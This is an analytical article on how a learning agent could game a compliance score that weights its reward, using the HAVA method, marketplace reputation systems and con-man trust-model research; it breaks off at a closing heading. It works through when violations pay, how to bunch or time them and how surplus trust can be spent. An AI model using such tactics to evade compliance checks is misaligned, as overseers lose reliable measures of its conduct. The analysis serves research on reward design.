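# How a learning agent can game a compliance score that weights its reward

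## What a compliance score is and why it resembles a seller's rating

A compliance score is a running number between 0 and 1 that sums up how well an agent has followed a set of norms. Some training methods multiply an agent's task reward by such a score, so that the same result earns less after a violation. This is called reward weighting, and it is meant to produce agents that follow the rules while doing their task. An agent that maximises the weighted reward may learn to do this, but it may also learn to manage the score, for instance by building up a good record and then breaking a rule when the score will stay high enough afterwards.

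People have long gamed the ratings that online marketplaces give sellers, and much of our knowledge of how scores are gamed comes from those marketplaces. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent specifically to exploit a score that weights its reward. The marketplace evidence is therefore an analogy, and its value depends on how similar the two kinds of score are.

### Rewards and norms

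Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the program, called the agent, receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then returns a number (the reward) and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Many tasks end (the game is over, the car has crossed the junction) and then restart. Each run is called an episode.

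Most methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent then maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. At the same γ, a loss 100 steps away counts for only about 0.37 of its size. This matters for norms because violating one often brings a reward at once and a loss later.

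The reward describes the task, and training doesn't push the policy to respect anything the reward leaves out. A driving program rewarded only for crossing a junction quickly will learn to drive aggressively. Designers who want other behavior have to build it in. In *HAVA*, Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) mention AlphaStar, a program that learned the strategy game StarCraft II and had to spend a minimum time "looking at" a place on the map before acting there, as a human player would. A designer can write a few rules like this by hand, but Varys and colleagues argue that hand-coding becomes prohibitively difficult once agents leave games for human society, where norms are numerous and mostly unwritten.

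The obvious way to add norms is to give each one its own penalty:

reward = task reward − c₁ × (breach of norm 1) − c₂ × (breach of norm 2) − …

The coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on are hard to choose. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe this problem for deep learning in general, where the penalties are added to the error that a neural network minimises, but most of it also applies here. A coefficient is meaningful only as an exchange rate between quantities that may have different units, such as speeding in kilometres per hour and blocking a doorway in seconds. The effect of changing it is hard to predict, a value that suits one task may fail on another, and a designer with several norms has to choose all the coefficients together. Testing each guess takes a full training run. In one example, which asked for a network with half its parameters removed, the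 search for a single coefficient took seven runs. For some problems no coefficient works, because small values give a solution that ignores the limit and large values give one that stays far below it and performs worse than it needs to.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that a penalty lets the system trade away a requirement. A language model that should never give an unsafe answer may give a few to be slightly more helpful. They propose instead to state the level that the system must meet and train under that constraint.

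### One score in place of many penalties

Varys and colleagues' method, HAVA, instead keeps a single compliance score, which they call the agent's "reputation". It compares each action with the norms, lowers the score after a violation, lets it recover while the agent complies, and multiplies the task reward by it. A delivery worth 10 yields a reward of 10 at a score of 1 and 3 at a score of 0.3. The designer no longer has to decide how much each norm is worth in task reward, but still has to decide how far the score falls and how fast it recovers.

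A penalty reduces the agent's reward once. A low score keeps reducing it until the score recovers, so the loss from a violation depends on what the agent would have earned in the meantime. Suppose a violation holds the score at 0 for ten steps. If the agent would have earned 5 at each step, it loses 50. If those ten steps bring no reward anyway, it loses nothing. An agent can therefore trade requirements away under a compliance score too, at least for any norm that the method does not enforce outright.

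In HAVA, the score is also part of the state the policy receives. The policy needs this input because the same action in the same situation can get a different reward depending on the score. But the input also lets the agent's behavior depend on the score, so an agent could be careful when its score is 0.4 and careless when it is 1.

Plain multiplication fails when rewards are negative. At a score of 0.3, a penalty of 10 shrinks to 3, which leaves the violator better off than an agent with a clean record. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes the same problem in training a robot, where rewards were scaled down according to the probability that a violation ends the episode. This reduced the task reward, as intended, but it reduced the penalties by the same factor. A policy that broke a constraint kept whatever it gained by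 doing so and also received a smaller penalty, which vanished for the most serious violations. The fix was to make every reward term zero or positive, so that good conduct adds reward and bad conduct forgoes it. HAVA instead uses a separate formula for negative rewards.

### How a reputation system works

Marketplaces face a related problem when strangers trade at a distance. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) points out that going to court often costs more than the goods are worth. A reputation system helps by collecting feedback on how people have behaved, combining it, and showing the result to those who might deal with them next. People then have a reason not to cheat, because cheating would harm their future trade. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this effect the shadow of the future.

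*Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality that someone actually has, from reputation, which is what a community believes about that quality based on ratings, reviews and referrals. A reputation system is meant to measure trustworthiness but can only compute reputation, so a person can improve their reputation without becoming more trustworthy.

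*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, distinguishes human feedback from automatic observation, as when a program on a file-sharing network records whether an exchange succeeded. The system described in eBay's *Feedback and seller ratings* relies mostly on human feedback. Buyers rate a transaction as positive, neutral or negative, sellers can give buyers only positive ratings, and the score appears next to the username. Others use it to decide whom to deal with. The survey also cites research in which reputable sellers earned a price premium.

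The simplest way to combine ratings is to add them up, with +1 for a good one and −1 for a bad one. Researchers have proposed many other trust models, meaning formulas that turn records of past conduct into an estimate of how far someone can be relied on. One of the best known is the beta reputation formula of Jøsang and Ismail:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The formula assumes that, before any ratings arrive, every probability of good conduct between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Updating that assumption with the ratings gives a beta distribution, and the score is its mean. A seller with seven good ratings and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.8. A seller with no ratings scores 1/2, which stands for "unknown".

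A long record is worth having because it reduces the effect of a bad rating. One bad rating lowers a newcomer's score from 0.5 to 0.33, but lowers the score of a seller with 98 good ratings only from 0.99 to 0.98.

Old ratings may be a poor guide to present conduct, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the old counts each time a new rating comes in. At 1, old ratings keep their full weight, and at 0 only the latest rating counts. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the formula to AI agents and the software tools they use, with ratings that lose half their weight every three days. Without new ratings, every score in this system drifts back towards 0.5, so a bad score improves even without good conduct.

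### Where the analogy holds and where it gives way

A seller with a rating and a learning agent whose reward is weighted by a compliance score face much the same choice, though different observers watch them. Either can gain now by breaking a norm, but the violation lowers its rating or score and so reduces its later income or reward. Whether the violation is worthwhile depends on how far the rating or score falls, how long it stays low, and how much is at stake in that time.

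A seller's rating depends mainly on feedback from buyers, and eBay says only about one in three leaves any. Buyers can also lie, or do each other favours. A compliance score in training normally comes from software that checks every action, so the agent has no raters to befriend or threaten, which rules out many kinds of marketplace fraud. The agent can still exploit conduct that the software fails to measure or measures wrongly. eBay's ratings have become somewhat more like this automated scoring. According to eBay's *Updates to Feedback*, British sellers have since April 2025 received an automatic positive rating seven days after a tracked parcel arrives on time, provided that the buyer has neither left feedback nor reported an issue.

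Jøsang and Ismail note that a change of name can erase a seller's feedback. eBay tries to prevent this by reserving the right to restrict related accounts and to stop a seller with a poor record from registering a new one. Unlike a seller, an agent in training cannot rename itself, because the training program attaches the score to it. But if the designer resets the score to its full value at the start of each episode, a new episode erases a low score, as a new account can for a seller.

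A compliance score differs from a seller's rating in its effect. Buyers largely avoid a seller with a poor rating, so the seller loses those sales entirely. It may also lose the chance to recover, since it needs trades to earn better ratings. A poor compliance score scales down the agent's reward but leaves it free to act, so it can always recover.

Marketplaces also scale sellers' earnings to some extent. Under eBay's *Below standard fee*, sellers in the lowest performance level have paid an extra 6% on each sale, on top of the usual fee, since April 2024. eBay sets that level once a month from cancelled orders and unresolved disputes, and no longer counts buyers' feedback. The seller level therefore resembles a compliance score more than the rating next to the username does, although it is much coarser. A seller with defects in 1.9% of transactions pays no surcharge and one with 2.1% pays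 the full amount, whereas a compliance score can change after every action.

The agent is more worrying than the seller because a seller has to risk a real business to learn how much misconduct they can get away with at a given rating. A learning agent gets thousands of episodes, about 35,000 in the traffic experiment of Varys and colleagues, and can try out violations at every level of the score.

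### Gaming a score and holding a norm

Banking means building up a good score by complying when it takes little sacrifice, in order to use it up on a profitable violation. For example, a shop assistant is banking if they account for every coin for a year so that nobody counts the till on the night they steal from it.

Timing means committing violations when the score reacts late, matters little or will not be used again. For example, a tenant who no longer needs a reference from the landlord may stop cleaning in the last month.

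Laundering means shedding a bad record or faking a good one without behaving any better. A restaurant with terrible reviews can close and reopen under another name, and the owner's friends can write its first ten reviews. Escaping a bad record by returning under a new identity is called whitewashing.

Real cases can combine banking and laundering. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, but the buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. Two of the men had good ratings, which they had gained partly through earlier honest sales (banking) and partly by rating each other favourably (laundering).

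An agent has internalised a norm if it follows the norm even when the score is absent, frozen or unaffected by what it does. For example, a driver who has internalised the speed limit keeps to it on an empty road without cameras, rather than braking only where they have learned there is a camera. This definition covers only the agent's behaviour, not what goes on inside it. Two agents can both finish training with a score of 1 even if only one has internalised the norm. To tell them apart, an observer would have to remove the score or hold it fixed.

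## How the HAVA method computes the score and what a violation costs

### From an action to a score

HAVA divides norms into two groups. The designer writes legal and safety norms by hand as hard rules, which determine the permitted actions in every state. If the agent picks any other action, the program carries out the closest permitted one. Social norms, such as how sharply drivers usually accelerate, are harder to write down, so Varys and colleagues have a model learn them from examples of behavior. The agent can break these social norms but not the hard rules, which take precedence when the two conflict.

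After each action, HAVA measures the distance d between the action the agent picked and the nearest one that the hard rules permit. It does the same for the social norms, and converts each distance into an alignment value between 0 and 1:

alignment value = (τ − d) / τ, or 0 if d exceeds τ

The tolerance τ (tau) is the distance at which an action counts as fully misaligned. With a tolerance of 1 km/h, a car 0.3 km/h outside the usual speed range gets 0.7, and one 5 km/h outside gets 0. HAVA keeps the lower of the two alignment values, δ (delta). An agent that attempts a forbidden action can therefore lose score even though the program blocks it.

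The compliance score, w, then changes as follows:

new w = min{w + α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001, δ}

A serious violation lowers the score w to δ at once. When the agent complies, δ is 1 and the score climbs by α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001 per step until it reaches 1. A higher α speeds up recovery. The climb is slowest near 0, where eʷ − 1 is almost 0. Varys and colleagues chose this shape as a metaphor for forgiveness, so that recovery takes longer after a serious violation than after a mild one.

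With α = 10, a score of 0 rises to 0.001, 0.012, 0.134 and 1 over four compliant steps. (Varys and colleagues print 0.141 for the third value, but their formula gives 0.134.) With α = 0.1, recovery takes 45 compliant steps, most of which raise the score only slightly. The score is 0.006 after five steps, 0.10 after 25, 0.54 after 40 and 1 after 45.

Finally, HAVA weights the task reward r by the new score:

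- if r is zero or positive, weighted reward = w × r
- if r is negative, weighted reward = (2 − w) × r

At a score of 0, a penalty therefore doubles, where plain multiplication would have cancelled it.

HAVA weights each step's reward by the score after the action, so a violation that takes the score to 0 also cancels any positive reward on that step, however large. The agent can still profit from such a violation if the gain comes later, as with a shortcut that brings it closer to its goal, or if the violation spares it a large penalty. A mild violation that leaves δ above 0 also lets it keep part of an immediate reward.

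The policy sees w, which determines how many compliant steps remain until full recovery, so the agent can learn to behave differently at different stages of recovery.

### The price of one violation

Take an agent with a score of 1 that violates a norm once and then complies until its score is back at 1. At some step in between, the score is w and the task reward is r. If r is positive, the agent receives wr and so loses (1 − w)r. If r is negative, it receives (2 − w)r, which equals r − (1 − w)|r|, where |r| is the size of r without its sign. The loss is (1 − w)|r| either way. Adding up these losses, with later ones discounted by γ, gives the price of the violation:

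price = Σ γᵏ (1 − wₖ) |rₖ|

Here k counts the steps from the violation, which is step 0, and wₖ and rₖ are the score and task reward at step k. The agent gains from the violation if the violation adds more than this loss to its discounted task reward.

Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step, and ignore discounting. A violation that takes the score to 0 then reduces the agent's total reward by 3.9 at α = 10, 13 at α = 0.5 and 37 at α = 0.1. Milder violations reduce it far less. At α = 0.1, the loss is about 13 if the score falls to 0.1 and only 1.7 if it falls to 0.5, because the agent skips the slow part of the recovery.

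The reward an agent loses for a violation has an upper limit, because the constant 0.001 keeps the score rising even at α = 0. Recovery from 0 then takes 1,000 steps, and the agent loses about 500 in reward. A designer would have to change the constant to make the loss larger.

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that rewards and penalties can only teach an agent to weigh a norm against other rewards. In their example, an agent that negotiates by email must not disclose private messages. Under this norm, closing the deal is no reason at all to disclose one. But an agent that weighs the penalty against the deal will disclose a message if the deal is valuable enough, even if the violation is certain to be discovered. The researchers concede that a trained network might contain something like a firm constraint, but say that nothing in the reward selects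 for it.

They recommend making it impossible for the agent to violate norms that no such gain should outweigh. HAVA's hard rules do this for the norms the designer has managed to write down. Other violations remain possible and are discouraged only by the loss of reward.

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) makes two objections to multiplying the reward by a factor after a violation. If the factor is 0, a second violation can't count for more than the first. If it lies between 0 and 1, a large enough reward still makes the violation worthwhile. The second objection applies to HAVA whenever δ stays above 0. At δ = 0.5, for example, a reward of 1,000 still yields 500. HAVA partly meets the first objection because each serious violation restarts the recovery, though how much reward the agent loses as a result depends on when the violation happens.

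### When violations are cheap

How much reward a violation loses depends on when it happens. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 100 at step 60 and nothing before that, with α = 0.1. It can jump a queue once to collect a second parcel, which raises the reward to 120 before weighting. If it jumps the queue at step 5, its score is back at 1 by step 50 and it earns the full 120. If it does so at step 55, its score on delivery is 0.006 and it earns less than 1. Jumping the queue increases the robot's final reward at any step up to 16, but not later. At step 16, it leaves a score of 0.93 on delivery and a reward of 112.

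The robot could also break the norm at each of the first 15 steps. The penalty would be no greater than for breaking it once, because its score would still be back at 1 by step 60.

When rewards arrive steadily, an agent that stands to gain from two violations also does best to commit them back to back. For the agent that earns 1 per step at α = 0.1, the first serious violation reduces total reward by 37. A second violation on the next step takes away only 1 more, because it delays the recovery by one step. If the agent waits ten steps, the second violation takes away about 10, and if it waits for a full recovery, another 37.

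A mild violation during the recovery may not slow it. The update takes the lower of the climbing score and δ, so δ has no effect while the climbing score is below it. After a serious violation at α = 0.1, the score stays below 0.5 for 39 steps. During those steps, the agent can stray from the social norms by half the tolerance every time, and the score will recover as fast as if the agent had complied.

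Once a violation exceeds the tolerance τ, its size doesn't affect how much score the agent loses. With τ at 1 km/h, a car 2 km/h outside the usual range loses as much score as one 20 km/h outside. An agent that is going to exceed the tolerance anyway therefore has no reason to keep the violation small.

An agent can also break a norm slightly all the time. Its score then settles at δ, and it keeps a fraction δ of its reward. At δ = 0.9, the agent gains from a steady violation if the violation raises the task reward by more than about 11%. A wide tolerance makes this easier, because the same deviation then lowers the score less.

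Several of these loopholes exist because an agent's HAVA score can recover after a violation. A score that never recovers creates a different problem, as happened in a public ranking of driving programs tested in the CARLA simulator. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), the ranking multiplied the percentage of the route that a program completed by a factor that shrank with each infraction. Programs could gain by stopping early to avoid further penalties, and the organisers later changed the formula to favour finishing the route. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) also notes that a program's score could fall as it completed more of a long route.

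Suppose a car commits one infraction in every tenth of the route, and each infraction multiplies its score by 0.8. The car scores 50 × 0.8⁵, or about 16, if it stops halfway, and 100 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 11, if it finishes. CARLA's ranking tests finished programs, whereas HAVA's score shapes training, but a designer of either has to decide how long a violation should count. Under HAVA, the car's score could recover, so it would have less reason to stop, but its early infractions might no longer affect the score by the end.

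*CaRL* (2025) describes a reward for training driving agents that treats serious infractions differently. It multiplies the progress in each time step by penalty factors, and the episode ends if the car collides, runs a red light or leaves the road. The agent then loses the reward it would have earned on the rest of the route, which is a lot at the start and almost nothing near the end. Collisions and running red lights also carry a fixed penalty, wherever they happen.

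### Three paths to a goal

Varys and colleagues illustrate HAVA's incentives with a grid of 49 squares, nine of which are lawn. The agent moves one square at a time, with a reward of -1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. A social norm forbids walking on the lawn, and any step onto it reduces the compliance score to 0.

The table compares the discounted total reward for three paths, with γ = 0.99. The red path is the least compliant, with two steps on the lawn followed by four compliant ones. The yellow path is more compliant, and the green path avoids the lawn.

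| α | Steps to recover from 0 | Red path | Yellow path | Green path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 75 | 67 |
| 2 | 7 | −5 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 6 | 67 |

At α = 10, the worst-violating path earns 86, while the compliant path earns 67. A violating path earns the most in five of the seven settings.

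The formula for the reward lost to a violation explains the sudden drops. Without weighting, the red path would earn about 90. At α = 10, the score returns to 1 on the step that reaches the goal, so walking on the lawn loses the agent only about 5. At α = 5, the recovery takes one step longer, so the agent receives the goal's reward of 100 weighted by a score of 0.26, and the loss jumps to about 75. The yellow path's total also drops sharply when the recovery lengthens from eight steps to nine, presumably because eight compliant steps separate the lawn from the goal.

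Varys and colleagues calculated these totals for paths they had chosen themselves, and did not report training an agent on the grid. The table therefore directly shows what the weighting rewards, but not what an agent would learn, though a profitable path of six steps isn't hard to find by trial and error.

### Crossing a junction

Varys and colleagues did train agents in their other experiment, which used the traffic simulator SUMO. The agent drives a car that must cross a busy junction from west to east, while a vehicle going from north to south has priority. A crossing takes about 22 seconds, divided into 220 steps, and at each step the agent accelerates, brakes or holds its speed. Every two metres it earns 10 plus the average of its last three speeds, and on all other steps it loses 1. The agent therefore has an incentive to break any norm that slows it down.

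The hard rules were a speed limit of 50 km/h and SUMO's model of safe driving, which has cars drive as fast as they can without an accident. For the social norms, Varys and colleagues simulated drivers with various top speeds and rates of acceleration, and trained a model to predict the lowest and highest usual speed at each moment. They set the tolerance at 1 km/h. The agent learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much reward each possible action will lead to.

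The simulated drivers finished crossing between time steps 217 and 225. After about 35,000 training episodes, agents with α = 10 and α = 0.5 finished at around step 200, earlier than any simulated driver. Agents with α = 0.1 finished at step 225 on average, at the slow end of the drivers' range.

Varys and colleagues also trained agents with only one of the two groups of norms. With hard rules alone, the agent accelerated abruptly to avoid waiting and finished at step 150. With social norms alone, and the simulator's safety rules switched off, the agent crossed without stopping for the other vehicle and finished at around step 160.

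Varys and colleagues compared the agents with the drivers using the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. For the agent with α = 0.1, the p-value was 0.42, so the test found no significant difference. For the agents with only one group of norms, the p-value was practically zero. When the hard rules and social norms can both be met, Varys and colleagues count a policy as aligned if its p-value exceeds 0.05.

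A p-value of 0.42 does not prove that the agent drives like people do. The test can miss real differences, and the "human" drivers were simulated. The test also doesn't account for order, so it may not distinguish two cars that reach the same speeds at different times. Above all, it cannot show why the agent complies, because the score weighted the agent's reward throughout.

The agent seems to have complied unevenly. Its deviation from the social norms had a median of 0 and a mean of 0.8 km/h. At least half of the deviations were therefore zero, and the rest averaged at least 1.6 km/h, which is beyond the point where the score drops to 0. An agent that bunches its violations would produce this pattern, but so would mistakes concentrated in one difficult stretch of road.

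Small, steady violations would hardly have benefited the agent here. If the reward counts speed in km/h, a car at 40 km/h receives 50 every two metres. Driving 0.1 km/h above the usual range would raise this to 50.1 but cut the score to 0.9, reducing the weighted reward to about 45.

Varys and colleagues also plot the score during a crossing for an agent with α = 0.5 and one with α = 0.1. Both violate the social norms seriously at around step 75, and both scores fall to 0. The simulated drivers stop at the junction at around step 100 and accelerate away at around step 200. An agent that drives like them would spend most of a 45-step recovery braking or standing still, when a low score reduces its reward least. A stationary car loses 1 per step, so it would lose about 37 in reward over a full recovery. At a steady 50 km/h it would lose roughly 1,500, again counting speed in km/h.

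The timing may be a coincidence, because drivers' speeds may be hardest to match while braking for a junction. Nobody appears to have tested this. One test would be to reward the agent for each step it waits, so that a low score would reduce its reward at that point, and see whether the violation disappears.

### Lowering α until compliance pays

When violations are profitable, Varys and colleagues suggest lowering α. On the grid, the green path earns 67 at every value of α, because an agent that never violates a norm never has to recover. A designer can therefore lower α until the compliant policy earns the most.

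Varys and colleagues also suggest how to choose α. If the reward comes only at the end, α should be low enough for the recovery to last as long as a compliant run of the task. If rewards arrive steadily, the recovery should cover a significant part of the run. At the junction, a recovery of 45 steps, about a fifth of the 220 actions, was enough.

Lowering α leaves a compliant agent's reward unchanged only if the checks never flag acceptable conduct. A model that has learned social norms from examples may do so by mistake, and a false alarm reduces the reward as much as a real violation does. At α = 0.1, one serious false alarm in every 100 steps would remove 37% of a steady reward, and the loss would be larger at a lower α.

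*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a similar limit in training language models. An auditing program scores each response for signs of cheating, and the training scales down the reward accordingly. At first, stricter scaling made the model better behaved and more useful, but beyond a point it also suppressed genuine responses. At the best setting for one model, genuine responses kept 78–82% of their reward and exploits kept only 5–7%. A mistake by that auditor reduces the reward for one response, whereas a mistake under HAVA also reduces later rewards.

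A designer also has to know when to stop trying new values of α. On the grid, Varys and colleagues could compare three known paths, and at the junction they could compare the agent with simulated drivers. A new task may allow neither comparison, and each value of α requires another training run. HAVA thus keeps some of the trial and error involved in choosing penalty coefficients, although a designer sets only α and τ, however many norms there are.

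Varys and colleagues appear to have published no follow-up by December 2026, but other researchers have worked on the same problem. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026) aims to guarantee that an agent learns to act on a set of ranked values, and measures how the computation required grows with the number of values. Its example is an autonomous vehicle that must balance safety, comfort and its own progress. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, trained agents to follow difficult norms in the game Pac-Man. They also propose a more scalable way to weight conflicting norms.

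### What the design closes off and what it leaves open

HAVA prevents the simplest kind of banking by capping the score at 1. An agent that has complied for 10,000 steps has no more protection than one that has just recovered, and a serious violation drops either agent's score to 0. Under the beta reputation formula, by contrast, one bad rating barely lowers the score of a seller with 98 good ones. An agent under HAVA can still violate a norm, recover while little reward is at stake, and violate it again.

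The design also rules out most laundering, since the agent can't change its identity within an episode and no other agent can vouch for it. The agent can still time its violations, because the score update doesn't depend on how much reward is at stake.

HAVA also can't penalize bad conduct that is common in the examples from which it learns social norms. Varys and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may adopt any behavior in those examples, even antisocial behavior, if the hard rules allow it. The simulated drivers sometimes broke the speed limit, and the agent trained on social norms alone did too. With the hard rules in place, the agent kept to the limit because those rules explicitly included it.

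An agent may be able to change which norms apply to it, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. In an example Alcaraz takes from earlier research, a "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but it may eat an orange ghost right next to it to protect itself. Eating ghosts earns extra reward, so the agent gains by seeking out orange ones. HAVA compares each action with what the norms permit in the current state, so an agent could do this and keep a score of 1. Alcaraz proposes tracking whether the agent itself brought about the exception and, if so, counting its later non-compliance against it.

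## Saving up good behaviour and spending it

Whether an agent benefits from saving up good behaviour depends largely on how much of it makes up for one violation. Researchers have worked out the exact amount for several trust models.

### The con-man's cycle

Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, study a program they call a con-man. It cooperates with a partner until the partner's trust in it reaches a chosen threshold, cheats once, and then cooperates until trust is back at the threshold before cheating again. If it takes the same number of cooperations to rebuild the trust each time, the con-man can repeat this cycle forever.

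The con-man follows a script and has no reward for a score to weight, so the results apply to reward weighting only by analogy. They show which scores an agent could exploit, but not what an agent would learn.

One of the models they examine, by Yu and Singh, keeps trust between −1 and 1. At high levels of trust, each cooperation closes a fraction α of the gap between the current trust and 1. (This α is unrelated to HAVA's.) Cheating widens the gap, dividing it by 1 + β, where β is a negative number that sets the severity of the penalty. Salehi-Abari and White prove that, for any threshold between 0 and 1:

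cooperations per act of cheating = ln(1 + β) / ln(1 − α)

With α = 0.1, β = −0.2 and a threshold of 0.8, cheating once at the threshold widens the gap between trust and 1 from 0.2 to 0.25, so trust falls to 0.75. The next three cooperations raise it to 0.775, 0.798 and 0.818. The formula gives 2.12 cooperations to recover, which rounds up to 3. Because the third cooperation takes trust slightly above 0.8, trust rises gradually from one cycle to the next, and a con-man that cheats in every fourth interaction ends up with trust close to 1.

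A designer can raise the number of cooperations the con-man needs for each act of cheating. With α = 0.025 and β = −0.35, it needs 18, but that number doesn't rise with repeated cheating.

For models based on the beta reputation formula, the number depends only on the threshold T:

cooperations per act of cheating = T / (1 − T)

At a threshold of 0.8, a seller needs four honest sales to make up for cheating once. For example, a seller with seven good ratings and one bad one scores 8/10. If it cheats, its score drops to 8/11, or 0.73, and four honest sales bring it back to 12/15, or 0.8.

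Salehi-Abari and White also analyse Regret and FIRE, two models that give recent ratings more weight. Both score a cooperation as 1 and an act of cheating as −1, and take a weighted average of these scores. In FIRE, a parameter λ sets how slowly old ratings fade. The table shows how many cooperations the con-man needs for each act of cheating, before rounding up.

| Threshold | Beta models | Regret (upper limit) | FIRE, λ = 8 |
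|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 5.67 | 4.08 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 5.77 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 9.39 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 39 | 13.76 |

The columns are not directly comparable, because a threshold of 0.8 is stricter on a scale from −1 to 1 than on one from 0 to 1. But none of the numbers grows beyond a fixed limit as the con-man keeps cheating.

FIRE also shows that a steep fall in trust can be a weak deterrent. With a shorter memory (λ = 4), one act of cheating lowers trust in an established con-man from 0.8 to 0.40, but five cooperations restore it. With a longer memory (λ = 32), trust falls only to 0.74, but restoring it takes eight cooperations.

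The con-man needs to know only its target threshold to plan its cycle against the beta models or Regret. Against FIRE and the Yu and Singh model, it also needs the model's parameters. A learning agent might not need them, since it could find a profitable cycle by trial and error.

### A price that rises with each violation

Salehi-Abari and White's own model, AER, changes the parameters of the Yu and Singh model each time the partner cheats:

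new α = α × (1 − |β|)

new β = β − g × (1 + β)

Both updates use the old value of β. The parameter g, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the penalty grows. After each instance of cheating, trust falls further and later cooperation rebuilds it more slowly.

With α = 0.1, β = −0.2 and g = 0.1 at the start, the con-man needs 4 cooperations to repair the first act of cheating, then 8, 15, 30 and 66 for the next four. The tenth takes about 13,600. In *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, Salehi-Abari and White prove that the number rises every time, so no fixed cycle can exploit AER forever. Enough cooperation still always restores trust.

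AER treats an honest mistake the same as a planned fraud. A partner that fails ten times by accident also needs thousands of cooperations to recover from the last failure, and the parameters never return to their starting values. That would be a serious drawback in training, where an agent breaks norms many times before it learns what they are.

HAVA resembles the models that the con-man can exploit because, at a given α, an agent needs the same number of compliant steps to recover from a score of 0 no matter how many violations it has already committed.

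### What an accurate score leaves out

The beta formula correctly estimates how often the con-man cooperates. The con-man cooperates four times for each time it cheats, or 80% of the time, and its score is 0.8.

The problem is how the con-man's partners use the score. If they deal on equal terms with everyone above 0.8, the con-man has no reason to cooperate more than it needs to stay just above that line. The score is also an average over all deals, but the con-man chooses which ones to cheat on. A buyer who reads 0.8 as a one-in-five risk of being cheated will be badly wrong if the con-man is honest on every cheap sale and cheats on every expensive one.

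Reward weighting has no such threshold, since any rise in the score increases a positive reward. But the size of the gain from a violation remains a problem, because HAVA's score update ignores it.

### Small sales and large frauds

Kerr (2007), in *Toward Secure Trust and Reputation Systems for Electronic Marketplaces*, calls this weakness value imbalance, meaning that a rating counts the same whatever the sale was worth. In Kerr's example, a seller with 100% positive feedback from five honest $1 sales takes $1,000 from a buyer and sends nothing. Its positive feedback falls only to 83.3%. Under the beta formula, its score would fall from 0.86 to 0.75, and six more honest $1 sales would restore it.

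Kerr made up these figures to illustrate the problem, but there are real cases, such as the attempt to sell a fake painting on eBay. Such cases show that people build up a good reputation and then exploit it, but not how often they do so or how much they earn from it. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested the tactic in a simulated market, where it earned more than honesty under four of five trust models.

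The obvious remedy is to give larger sales more weight. Gaur, Sharma and Bedi (2013), in *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce*, reviewed a range of reputation systems and found only one that accounted for a sale's value. They propose changing a seller's reputation after each sale by a fraction that grows with the sale's value. In their worked example, the fraction is 0.52 for a sale worth 100 and 0.92 for a sale worth 2,500.

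This weighting is too weak to stop a seller from building a reputation on small honest sales and then cheating on a large one. The weighting fraction always lies between 0.5 and 1, so even the largest sale counts at most twice as much as the smallest. Under the formula, a seller with a reputation of 0.45 who cheats on a sale worth 2,500 drops to 0.03. Seven honest sales worth 1 each then lift it back above 0.45.

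Gaur and colleagues found one exception, Kerr's own system, Trunits, in which weight is proportional to value. A seller holds units of trust and must set some aside to cover each sale. An honest sale returns the units plus 20%, and a dishonest one destroys them. In Kerr's example, one unit covers $5, so a seller who starts with one unit and makes five honest $1 sales can then cover $6 of sales. To cover $1,000, the seller would have to complete about $5,000 of honest sales.

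### Trust that a seller doesn't need

Kerr argues that a rational seller under Trunits will keep putting off cheating. Suppose it has enough units to cover a $50 sale, and the goods cost it $25. If it cheats now, it makes $50 and loses the units. If it is honest now and cheats the next buyer, it makes $25 and then $50. At the next sale it faces the same choice, so it waits again.

The argument assumes that another buyer will come along and that the seller will have more to sell. It also leaves out discounting. An agent that values the next sale at γ times the present one compares 50 with 25 + 50γ, so it should cheat at once if γ is below 0.5. At values of γ common in reinforcement learning, such as 0.99, it should wait. Such an agent would behave well for as long as it expected further sales, without having internalised any norm.

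Even a patient seller may have more trust than it needs for honest sales, a problem Kerr calls surplus trust. Suppose a seller can make only five items a week, priced at $100 each, and already has the trust units to cover them. Each week's honest sales return those units plus 20%, enough to cover another $100. The seller has no sixth item to sell, so it can use the extra units to cheat one buyer out of $100 every week without hurting its honest sales.

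An agent can build up surplus trust under any score that keeps growing past the level needed for full reward. It can then commit violations without losing any reward until the surplus runs out.

### Hoarding upload credit

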